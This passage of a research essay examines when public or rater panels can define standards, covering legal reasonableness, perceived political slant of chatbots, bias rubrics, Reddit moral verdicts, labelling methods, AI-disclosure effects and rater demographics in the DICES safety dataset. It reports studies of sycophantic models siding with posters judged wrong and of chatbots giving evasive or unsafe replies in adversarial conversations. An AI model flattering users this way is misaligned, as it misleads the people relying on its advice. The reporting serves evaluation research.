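| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 12.8 | 18.5 | 22.2 |

Tobia also fitted an equation to these answers. If *R* is the legally reasonable amount, *A* the average and *I* the ideal, then

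log *R* = *c* + 0.36 log *A* + 0.65 log *I*,

where *c* is a constant. The ideal therefore counted for nearly twice as much as the average. In the second experiment, which covered more everyday matters, the two counted about equally, at 0.49 each.

The evidence is weaker where people in the third experiment judged what was reasonable without the legal introduction. There, the average made no statistically significant difference, and an equation that used only the ideal did almost as well as one that used both. The pattern is also based on group means, and different people supplied the average, ideal and reasonable figures. If half the group took "reasonable" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal, the mean would land in between even though no individual had mixed the two. A panel's answer could therefore be a standard that none of its members holds.

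Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues later asked 2,351 people in ten countries 33 such questions. In nine countries, the median legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85% of the questions. In India it did so on only 30%, which is no better than chance. Some Indian respondents may have misunderstood the task, because their answers were odd in other ways too, such as giving an ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren that was higher than the average.

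The amounts varied a good deal. Italians put the reasonable number of loud events at 20 a year, and Americans put it at 10. Researchers recruited people differently in each country, so these figures don't measure national tolerance for noise. But they show that people can form a judgment in the same way and still reach different answers. A company therefore can't assume that an Italian panel's answers will match what Americans consider reasonable.

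### Asking what is normal or what is best

Suppose a court asks a panel only what wait for trial is normal. Going by the figures in the table, the panel would accept 12 weeks, because people think the average is 17 weeks, even though 12 weeks is longer than they consider legally reasonable. If the court instead asks only what wait is best, the panel would reject eight weeks, which people consider reasonable.

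The same thing can happen with chatbots. Raters who judge whether a reply is "normal" may compare it with what other chatbots write, so if every developer makes its product more flattering, a flattering reply will be more likely to pass. Raters who look for the best possible reply will mark down many that nobody would call unreasonable. A developer can't fix this by asking both questions and averaging the answers, because the weights changed from one of Tobia's experiments to the next. If the rule uses the word "reasonable", the rating form should ask whether the reply is reasonable.

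Even then, information about common practice can dominate people's judgments. Jaeger (2021) gave 99 Americans accounts of accidents in which either 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution. That percentage affected their judgments of negligence, but whether the precaution was worth its cost had no effect. The instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have encouraged people to think about custom, but real jury instructions often use similar words.

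Tobia goes further and argues that courts *should* treat reasonableness as a mixture of the average and the ideal. Many law professors seem to agree. In a survey of more than 600 in the United States, 84% thought that custom should inform legal judgments of what is reasonable, and 70% thought that what is good or fair should. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, holds that this mixed idea is what would remain after researchers had removed errors such as hindsight bias. But inferring how courts should use a word from how people use it requires a further premise, such as that legal terms should keep their ordinary meaning. The experiments can't establish that premise, and someone who thinks the public's standards are too low has little reason to accept it.

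### Political slant as the public sees it

Political neutrality seems better suited to public judgement. Disputes about values have no agreed correct answer to compare a reply with, and a chatbot that half the country considers partisan has failed to achieve part of neutrality's purpose.

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of language models' answers to political questions. They put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They removed the models' names and had people compare the answers in pairs. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each.

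*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

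In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a newer round from late summer 2025. Democrats again saw less slant than Republicans, but they still perceived three of the five major models as leaning left. People rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, furthest left. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted.

### Whether the raters mistook fact for slant

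If members of one party reject a well-established finding, an accurate answer will look partisan to them. The researchers give two reasons to think this doesn't explain their results. Their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and members of both parties and independents saw slant on many of them.

An answer about the death penalty illustrates the first reason. A model from Alibaba favoured abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. People who agree on every fact about executions could still notice that it takes a side.

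The agreement between parties is good evidence that Republicans weren't simply complaining about answers they disliked, because Democrats had no such motive to see a leftward slant. It is weaker evidence that the answers were unfair, since a Democrat can recognise an answer as typical of what Democrats believe and also think it is correct. The slant ratings show which party people think an answer resembles, but they don't establish the norm needed to say that a chatbot shouldn't give it.

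The researchers caution that perceived slant is one of several criteria for judging political content. Hall accepts that people may find a false answer neutral and a true one slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". That may well improve an answer about the death penalty, but not every answer. In February 2024, for example, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

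The verdict also depends on which public is asked. Conservatives in many English-speaking countries support government-funded health care, so an answer that seems left-wing to Americans may seem ordinary to a British panel. A company that serves both countries has to decide whose political centre to treat as neutral.

### Neutrality by written rubric

Developers have mostly taken another route. They write down what counts as political bias and have a language model score answers against the list.

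OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and refusing to answer for no good reason. The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One of its models, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and all the models did worse on angrily worded questions, especially liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI had written to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

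Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one favouring Democratic health policy and one favouring Republican health policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

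The public rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, yet Anthropic's test put it near the top for even-handedness. The tested versions and settings may have differed, but both results could also be true of a single model. It might write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour the left when someone asks what the country should do. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters could measure only the second behaviour, because they saw answers to the same neutral question and never saw how a model treats two users who want opposite things.

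Model graders using a rubric score more consistently than people do. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with two other model graders on 92% and 94% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This agreement is evidence that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid, and the graders sometimes read the same rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs, while Claude failed them because that reply hadn't done what the user wanted. Many lay raters might have called the evasive reply neutral.

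The choice of questions and scoring rules can matter even more. In 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and got similar results. The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words. Without that limit the share fell to 62%, and without any of the *Post*'s writing instructions it fell to 34%.

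The writer then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed questions with a fringe position on one side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 15.8% of its answers. But 72.6% of its answers showed some preference for the left under a stricter rubric, which counted any such preference even in answers that mentioned both sides.

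In that last version of the test, public opinion determines only which questions are open enough to deserve two sides, and a rubric determines whether the answer presents them. This seems better than asking the public to do both, because people know their own views on tariffs but can't easily compare thousands of replies. However, the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and a third of a party can believe something false.

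Hall's main objection to the developers' tests is that companies are grading their own products with their own models, so the public has little reason to trust the scores. An outside organisation could answer much of this objection by running the same rubric. It would still have to justify the rubric's list of faults, which it can't do just by applying the list consistently.

### Reddit verdicts as correct answers

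Moral judgment raises a harder form of the same problem, because people disagree about whether it has correct answers. Some AI researchers have taken their answers from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *Scruples*, collected 625,000 such judgments on 32,000 stories and used them to train and test models. They kept the spread of opinion on each story rather than reducing it to a single verdict.

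If the aim is to predict what the forum will decide, its verdict is the correct answer by definition. Calling a model *morally* accurate because it matches the forum requires much more justification. The official verdict comes from the comment with the most upvotes after 18 hours, and early comments have more time to collect upvotes, so the top comment may not represent the voters. The voters may not resemble the people whose moral views matter. They also hear only one side, and a skilled storyteller can make the other person look awful. Even if none of this distorted the result, matching the forum would show moral accuracy only if majority opinion either makes an act wrong or reliably indicates that it is wrong.

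Other uses of the same verdicts can tolerate some mistakes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. If the forum had been too harsh in one case out of five, and the models had sided with the poster in all of those cases, they would still have sided with a poster who was in the wrong in 31% of all cases. So the finding that models excuse too much would hold even with a fairly high error rate in the verdicts, but a ranking that separates two models by two percentage points would not.

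### When people prefer a model's moral advice

Other researchers ask lay people to rate moral reasoning directly. *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) gave 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without revealing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

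In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The word "perceived" in the title limits the finding to how people see the advice. Ratings from Americans can show whether they see GPT-4o as a good moral adviser, provided that the sample of people and dilemmas is sound. The ratings show that GPT-4o gives better advice than Appiah only if we assume that lay readers can recognise better advice. They may instead prefer advice that is kinder, better organised or closer to what they already thought. Appiah's column may also differ from the advice he would give in private, because it has to interest thousands of readers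 besides the one who wrote in.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives reason for doubt. People discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as higher in quality and trusted it more. They preferred what was probably the worse advice. The effect may be smaller when people read about a stranger's dilemma, since they have less to gain from hearing that the stranger did nothing wrong.

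Philosophers who think morality depends on people's attitudes rarely mean the first reactions of whoever is available, so their views give little support to using lay raters as the moral standard. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer, who is impartial and knows all the relevant facts, would approve of it. A rater who spends a minute on each dilemma is far from meeting those conditions.

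### Conditions for treating the verdict as the standard

To tell whether a panel's verdict is itself the standard, it helps to ask whether the raters could all agree and still be wrong. If an answer about the death penalty is meant to seem neutral to the public, it fails when everyone finds it slanted, so the panel's verdict is the standard. Gemini's answer about Hitler, however, is bad even if every rater is content with it.

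Someone must also have given the public that authority. A legislature can do this through the wording of a law, and a company can do it for its own product by announcing that "neutral" means what users across the political spectrum accept. The company must then count votes in a way that matches that definition. If a panel has 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and an answer seems neutral to all of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, it wins 60% of the vote but fails the company's standard, which requires acceptance within each party.

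The raters must represent the target population, and they need to see whatever the standard depends on. To judge even-handedness, they need to see both requests in an opposing pair. Their judgement should also stay the same when they are better informed. If most of them change their minds after learning that a reply left out an important fact, their first answer was a poor guide even to their own standards.

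Some questions should not be left to public judgement. A company can reasonably let its users decide how blunt a chatbot should be, because they are the ones it affects. But it shouldn't let them decide whether the chatbot may give worse help to an unpopular minority, even if a large and representative panel calls that reasonable.

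## How the question and the surrounding information change the verdict

Even when a panel has the authority to set a standard, its verdict depends on what researchers ask and what else they tell the raters. In Tobia's experiments, people gave different amounts when asked what was "average", "reasonable" or "ideal", which is unsurprising because the words mean different things. But verdicts also shift between questions that should logically have the same answer, and when raters learn a fact that they should ignore under the standard.

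### Describing an item or judging it

Suppose a school bans meals that contain a lot of fried food. A researcher can show people a photograph of a meal and ask a *descriptive question*, whether it contains a lot of fried food, or a *normative question*, whether it breaks the rule. Anyone who answers yes to one should answer yes to the other. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's answers to the two kinds of question match.

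They wrote four fictional codes, each of which banned anything with at least one of three features:

- The dress code banned clothes that showed a lot of skin, short shorts or skirts, and clothes with text or pictures on them.
- The school meal policy banned meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- The apartment building's pet code banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
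- The forum guidelines banned negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and hired online workers to judge them. For every item, 20 workers saw only the list of three features and said which were present. If a worker reported any of them, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the code. Another 20 workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. Nobody did both tasks for the same code, so the experiment compares answers from two groups of similar people.

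The workers who only described the items were harsher. The average gap between the two groups, ignoring its direction, ranged from 8 percentage points for clothing to 20 for dogs, according to Zewe's *Study*, an MIT News article about the research. Some of that gap is due to chance, since two groups of 20 will differ by about 12.5 points on average when opinion on an item is evenly split. Chance differences mostly cancel out if we keep track of which group was harsher on each item. By that measure, descriptions produced more violations than direct judgments under all four codes, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

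A shift of that size matters most for borderline items. If 60% of people report a banned feature in a meal but only 45% say the meal breaks the policy, a majority vote bans it under the first question but not the second. The two groups gave significantly different answers for 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the describers disagreed with the rest.

### Why descriptions came out harsher

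People who have read a dress code know that the clothes are for an office or school, which may affect how they judge "a lot of skin". To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues had a third group describe the items after learning the setting but not the rule. This group's answers still differed from the direct judgments, and for meals and dogs, knowing the setting made no significant difference to the descriptions. It also didn't matter whether workers judged compliance or violation, or whether they gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

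Part of the gap could arise simply because describers had three chances to condemn each item. A careless worker who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time would condemn about 14% of faultless items (1 − 0.95³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because workers who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. Let *p* be a rater's confidence that a meal has too much fried food, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a violation. The rater does best to report a violation only if

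*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, the rater needs to be more than 50% sure before saying that the meal breaks the rule. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the rater needs to be more than 67% sure. Someone who is 60% sure will then say that the meal contains a lot of fried food but won't say that it breaks the rule. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. It also used invented rules that affected nobody, so people might be even more lenient when a real person could lose a job or an account.

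### What happens to a model trained on descriptions

Developers often train moderation models on descriptive labels, partly because they can reuse labels collected for another purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on descriptive labels and others on the verdicts of people who had read the rule, then tested how well each predicted such verdicts. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where people who had read the rule saw none.

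Switching from direct judgments to descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, a larger language model trained on descriptions was 2.1% more accurate than a smaller one. Training the smaller model on direct judgments instead raised its accuracy by 5.5%, although results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

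Wallach and colleagues advise breaking a vague concept such as "demeaning" into signs that a reader can spot. The list makes raters more likely to apply the same definition, but a researcher can't work out their verdict by counting the signs afterwards. It seems better to show raters both the rule and the list, ask for a verdict, and have them mark the signs that support it.

Paul Röttger and colleagues had earlier drawn a different distinction, between asking raters for their own view of what is hateful and asking them to apply a platform's detailed definition. Both questions are descriptive in the sense used here, because neither requires raters to judge whether a post should count as a violation. A developer can therefore write careful guidelines, train raters to follow them, and still get a model that is stricter than the raters would have been if asked to make that judgment.

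People may be more lenient than a rule's writers intended. A school that wants to reduce children's fat intake, for example, may prefer the stricter reading of its own policy. The direct question is the right one for reproducing how people enforce a rule, but the rule's writers may have wanted it enforced differently.

### Knowing that one work copies another

Background facts can change a verdict even when the question stays the same. In a copyright trial, jurors hear how both works were created and then have to judge similarity from the works alone. *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) tested whether people can set the background aside.

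In their first experiment, 152 online workers rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The researchers told everyone to base their answers "entirely on a comparison of the works themselves." They told half the workers that the second artist had copied the first, and the other half that the second artist hadn't known of the first work. The average rating was 4.61 in the group told of copying and 4.28 in the other group.

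The effect varied across the eight pairs. The rating rose from 3.51 to 4.20 for one pair of rugs but barely changed for a pair based on the painting *American Gothic*. Only two pairs showed a statistically significant difference when tested separately, and without those two the overall result was no longer significant at the usual threshold.

The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a scale from 1 to 10. This time everyone knew that one photograph was a copy and that a finding of similarity could make the copier liable. Some people read that the original photographer had spent two months on the shot, and others read that it had taken ten minutes. The average rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group. The share of people who rated the photographs 5 or lower was 17.4% in the two-month group, compared with 25.9% in the other.

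In the first experiment, people who knew about the copying may have looked harder for similarities, or they may have disapproved of the copier and wanted to find against him. The first explanation works less well for the second experiment, because everybody knew about the copying, and knowing how hard the photographer worked doesn't show people where to look for similarities. People may instead have felt that copying was worse when the work had taken two months. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work doesn't earn copyright protection, so that feeling should not have counted under the law.

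The evidence for the effect of effort is weaker than it first appears. The researchers also tested whether people gave higher ratings when the copy had cut the original's sales by more than 60%. After the first results showed no effect of sales, they dropped that comparison and recruited more people for the one about effort. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely, and the difference in the effort comparison was only moderately significant (*p* = 0.03).

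A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the participants rated similarity on a scale, while a jury has to decide whether it crosses a threshold. A half-point difference on a ten-point scale might change few verdicts if most works are clearly on one side of the threshold. The jurors in the tattoo case knew about the tracing and still found for the defendant, so knowledge of copying doesn't decide a case on its own.

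The way a court presents the works can also mislead. Balganesh and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Jamie Lund on disputes over musical compositions. Listeners were supposed to compare only the tunes and words, but when they heard recordings, they couldn't separate the composition from the performance. Raters who compare two chatbots' arguments as spoken audio may have the same difficulty if one voice is more pleasant.

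### The same picture by a designer or an AI

Telling raters that an AI system was involved can affect their verdict in the same way as telling them about copying. Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025), told 397 American adults about a company that wanted marketing images in the style of an invented painter, Jessica Cassatt. Half read that the company hired a freelance designer, and the other half read that it used an AI image generator. Both groups read that the creator drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings, and that Cassatt had sued.

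Everyone then saw Cassatt's picture and the company's picture. The researchers swapped the two for half the participants and used a different pair of pictures for some, so the result didn't depend on one image. They explained that infringement requires substantial similarity, that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, and that participants should consider only the artistic expression in the original. Participants then rated how far they agreed with several statements, from 0 for strongly disagree to 6 for strongly agree:

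| | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| As the original artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |

The average answer moved from mild disagreement to slight agreement. The two groups' similarity ratings differed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, so they still overlapped heavily. People also favoured somewhat harsher remedies against the company that had used AI. They awarded average damages of $7,719 against it and $5,931 against the company that had hired a designer, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

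The replication, with 204 new participants, changed the company to a small business in case people had been punishing a large one for replacing an artist. The results were similar. Agreement on substantial similarity averaged 2.29 for the designer and 2.92 for the AI, and agreement on infringement averaged 1.95 and 2.77.

In the main experiment, participants also rated how much the pictures resembled each other in appearance. The averages were 3.81 for the designer and 4.10 for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI label may therefore have affected participants' legal judgment more than their perception of the pictures. Participants also thought using the AI was less fair and less ethical, and being asked whether the pictures were "substantially similar" may have let them express that disapproval more than a plain question about appearance did.

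Some participants may also have assumed that an AI generator copies from its training data more directly than a designer copies from memory. That assumption could reasonably affect a verdict on infringement, but not a judgment of how similar two visible pictures are.

Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, found much the same in a simulated lawsuit over visual works. People were more likely to find that a work infringed, and less likely to accept a fair use defence, when the researchers described it as AI-generated. They also rated its artistic merit lower. Two separate research teams found this pattern, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. However, Avery and Schuster ran both their experiments in 2023, and they expect attitudes to change as AI becomes more familiar.

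More recent evidence suggests that the preference for human work persists. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans gave people identical creative writing and varied only what they said about its author. Across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, readers gave lower ratings when they believed that an AI had written or helped to write the text. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Changing the genre, the narrator or the characters didn't reliably reduce the drop, and neither did several interventions suggested by earlier research.

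People's ratings may not match their behavior. In a 2025 experiment with 654 people, Abel found that readers rated a short story lower when it carried an AI label. But they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it, even the 36% who said they valued human writing more. A publisher who looked only at the ratings would overestimate how many readers the label would drive away.

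### Pointing out the similarities

Lawyers also direct jurors' attention to specific details. In a song dispute, an expert may play the same four notes from each song several times, after which a juror can hardly miss them. An ordinary listener hearing both songs without that help might not notice them.

In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia describe an experiment on whether people find substantial similarity more often after being told what the alleged similarities are. They predict that people will, but the description gives no results. If the prediction holds, they may argue that courts should replace the *Arnstein* test with one that examines what ordinary audiences actually perceive.

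Such a result would not show which verdict was right. If the legal question is whether ordinary listeners recognise the borrowing, expert guidance spoils the test. But guidance may make the verdict more accurate if the question is whether the defendant took protected expression, as Judge Wardlaw argued. AI evaluators face the same choice when deciding whether to highlight a doubtful sentence in a chatbot's answer before asking raters if the answer is misleading. Highlighting will probably lead more raters to object to the sentence, but ordinary users won't see it highlighted.

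### What users expect from a model

Chatbot raters usually have opinions about the companies and models before they start. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those opinions matter. The researchers had 162 people each use one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each person saw a web page that described either their actual model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

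Participants then worked with the model to reproduce a picture, write a message about a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The researchers asked for their impressions before and after.

At the start, people whom the description led to expect a stronger model than they got rated its perceived intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those led to expect a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap, but some of it remained after all three tasks.

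The description changed how people worked but had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model they actually used. On the initials task, people who thought they had a stronger model sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. People who thought they had a weaker model wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves.

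People's performance on the tasks also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when the model exceeded expectations and when people came to feel more capable of working with it. A company that oversells a model may therefore get better first impressions but more disappointment later.

The finding about performance needs some caution. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.30, roughly as well as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. These scores may be too noisy to reveal a real link between quality and people's opinions. The analysis also concerns changes in opinion, and people who begin with low expectations have more room to improve theirs, so it doesn't show that quality has no effect on the final rating. The remaining gap between groups is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned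 the descriptions independently of the real models.

### What blinding can repair

Researchers can remove much of this influence by hiding the source from raters, known as blinding, as Chatbot Arena does. Telling raters to ignore the source is a poor substitute. *Judging Similarity* and *AI Artists on the Stand* both told people to consider only the works, but the background information still affected their answers.

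Raters may recognise a model's style even when its name is hidden. They may also assume a source when none is given. Avery and Schuster cite Joo-Wha Hong's theory that people who see an unlabelled picture assume a human made it. If that is right, blind ratings of AI pictures will be close to the ratings the same pictures would get under a human artist's name.

Blinding is also difficult when raters need the information for another part of their job. A jury has to hear the evidence of copying to decide whether the defendant copied. A court could have a second jury compare the works without hearing that evidence, but this would add cost and delay. An evaluator can separate the two tasks more easily by giving one group of raters the output and another the account of how the system produced it.

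Where hiding the source is impractical, researchers can label answers at random as written by a chatbot or a person and report the results for each label separately. If 55% of raters find an answer unfair under the chatbot label and 40% do under the person label, the label accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. This comparison works like the control group in a trade mark survey, and it is more informative than a single figure from raters who each guessed the author.

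Morabito and colleagues propose measuring raters' expectations with a short questionnaire and adjusting for them. That could help with ratings collected inside a product, where users already know its name. But some people expect a model to do well because it has worked well for them before. Adjusting for their expectations could remove part of the quality the researcher wants to measure.

None of this fixes a badly chosen question. The workers in Balagopalan and colleagues' study saw no label, but their verdicts still depended on whether they were describing an item or applying a rule.

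### When the context belongs in the judgment

Blinding can also remove information that raters need. If a chatbot replies "Yes, go ahead", a rater can't tell whether that is safe without knowing whether the user asked about cutting their hair or stopping their medication.

A researcher can decide whether to give raters a fact by asking whether changing it would change the correct answer under the standard. How long a photographer spent on a picture doesn't affect how similar a copy is to it, so raters judging similarity shouldn't be told this. Whether the copier knew the copying was unlawful does affect whether the infringement was wilful, which can increase damages. A researcher who needs both judgments should collect the similarity ratings first and then reveal what the copier knew.

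The same label can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. Avery and Schuster's participants also rated how much they agreed that using the new picture was a fair business practice, and average agreement was 2.91 for the designer and 2.05 for the AI. Someone who objects to replacing artists with software has a reason to rate the two cases differently, even though the pictures are identical. Avery and Schuster don't argue that the bias they found is immoral or unjust.

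For an observer-defined standard, raters should usually know what the target population will know. A company that wants to find out whether a video would deceive viewers has to show it to raters without an AI label. If it wants to know how much viewers will enjoy a video that it must label, it should include the label, because blind ratings may be too favourable. A business choosing between two models for its staff should hide their names, but one that wants to predict how satisfied customers will be with a famous brand should leave the name on.

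Some scholars think moral context belongs even in judgments of similarity. Before the experiments, Balganesh had argued that courts should openly treat substantial similarity as a judgment about whether the copier wronged the author. On that view, jurors who respond to an author's effort may be doing their job. If the law adopted this approach, the parties could argue about how much effort should count. But jurors who give credit for effort under the present rule are applying a standard the Supreme Court has rejected, and the defendant has no way of knowing it.

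## Who is on the panel and whether it represents the public

A panel's verdict depends on who is on it, even when the question is well chosen and the raters don't know the source. If a company wants to know whether the public finds its chatbot offensive, the panel has to resemble the public, or differ from it only in ways that don't affect the answer.

### From the public to the finished panel

Only some people in the target population have signed up for a recruitment platform, and fewer are eligible for a particular study. Fewer still accept the task, finish it and pass the quality checks. At each stage, the people who remain may differ from those who do not.

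The target population can be a product's users rather than a whole country. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, were choosing between two filters that keep controversial questions away from a business chatbot, so they wanted the judgment of its users. They recruited people on Prolific who were fluent in English, aged 21 to 80, had an undergraduate degree and lived in one of six English-speaking countries. Of 86 participants, 80 passed the attention check. Requiring a degree makes sense for office software, though it would be odd in a survey of the general public. But the participants resembled the users only in the traits the researchers screened for, and may never have used the product.

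Quality checks can change a panel's makeup too. When Aroyo and colleagues removed unreliable raters from DICES, their set of rated chatbot conversations, they cut 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been more careless, but one sign of unreliability was giving every conversation the same label, and a few people may sincerely have found every conversation safe. If most of those people were men, removing them made the panel stricter than the original group.

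### Earlier studies of toxic comments

Before turning to chatbots, researchers mostly used social media comments to study how raters' backgrounds relate to their ratings. In a 2021 study of 17,280 raters by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call a comment toxic, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs were more strongly related to how offensive they found anti-Black posts than to how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African-American English.

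*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Biester and colleagues that found no significant difference between male and female annotators on four language tasks.

A panel without members of the targeted group can be too lenient or too strict. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Outsiders may miss an insult that members recognise, or object to a joke that members themselves would tell.

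### Chatbot conversations in DICES

Researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare how different groups rate a single conversation. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to allow that comparison. In its main part, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. The final panel had 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a yes to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

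In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical racial gap is probably smaller.

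For their full analysis, Homan and colleagues added 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India, bringing the totals to 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation. The statistical model gave every rater and every conversation its own baseline and estimated how race, gender, age and education changed the ratings. With the other traits held constant, neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself.

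The difference between women's and men's ratings depended on ethnicity. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among East Asian raters they reported fewer. These differences partly cancel out when all women are compared with all men. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but the exact size of that gap is uncertain because the panel had only 24 East Asian raters, counting both women and men. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the main text, older people gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption, "unsafe" ratings decreased with age.

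In an earlier analysis of the 990 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues measured how much each pair of raters differed across 24 safety questions. They found significant differences between American and Indian raters, but this measure doesn't show which rater in a pair was stricter. They recruited raters through two pools, and the difference between the pools was not statistically significant.

### Generated images in DIVE

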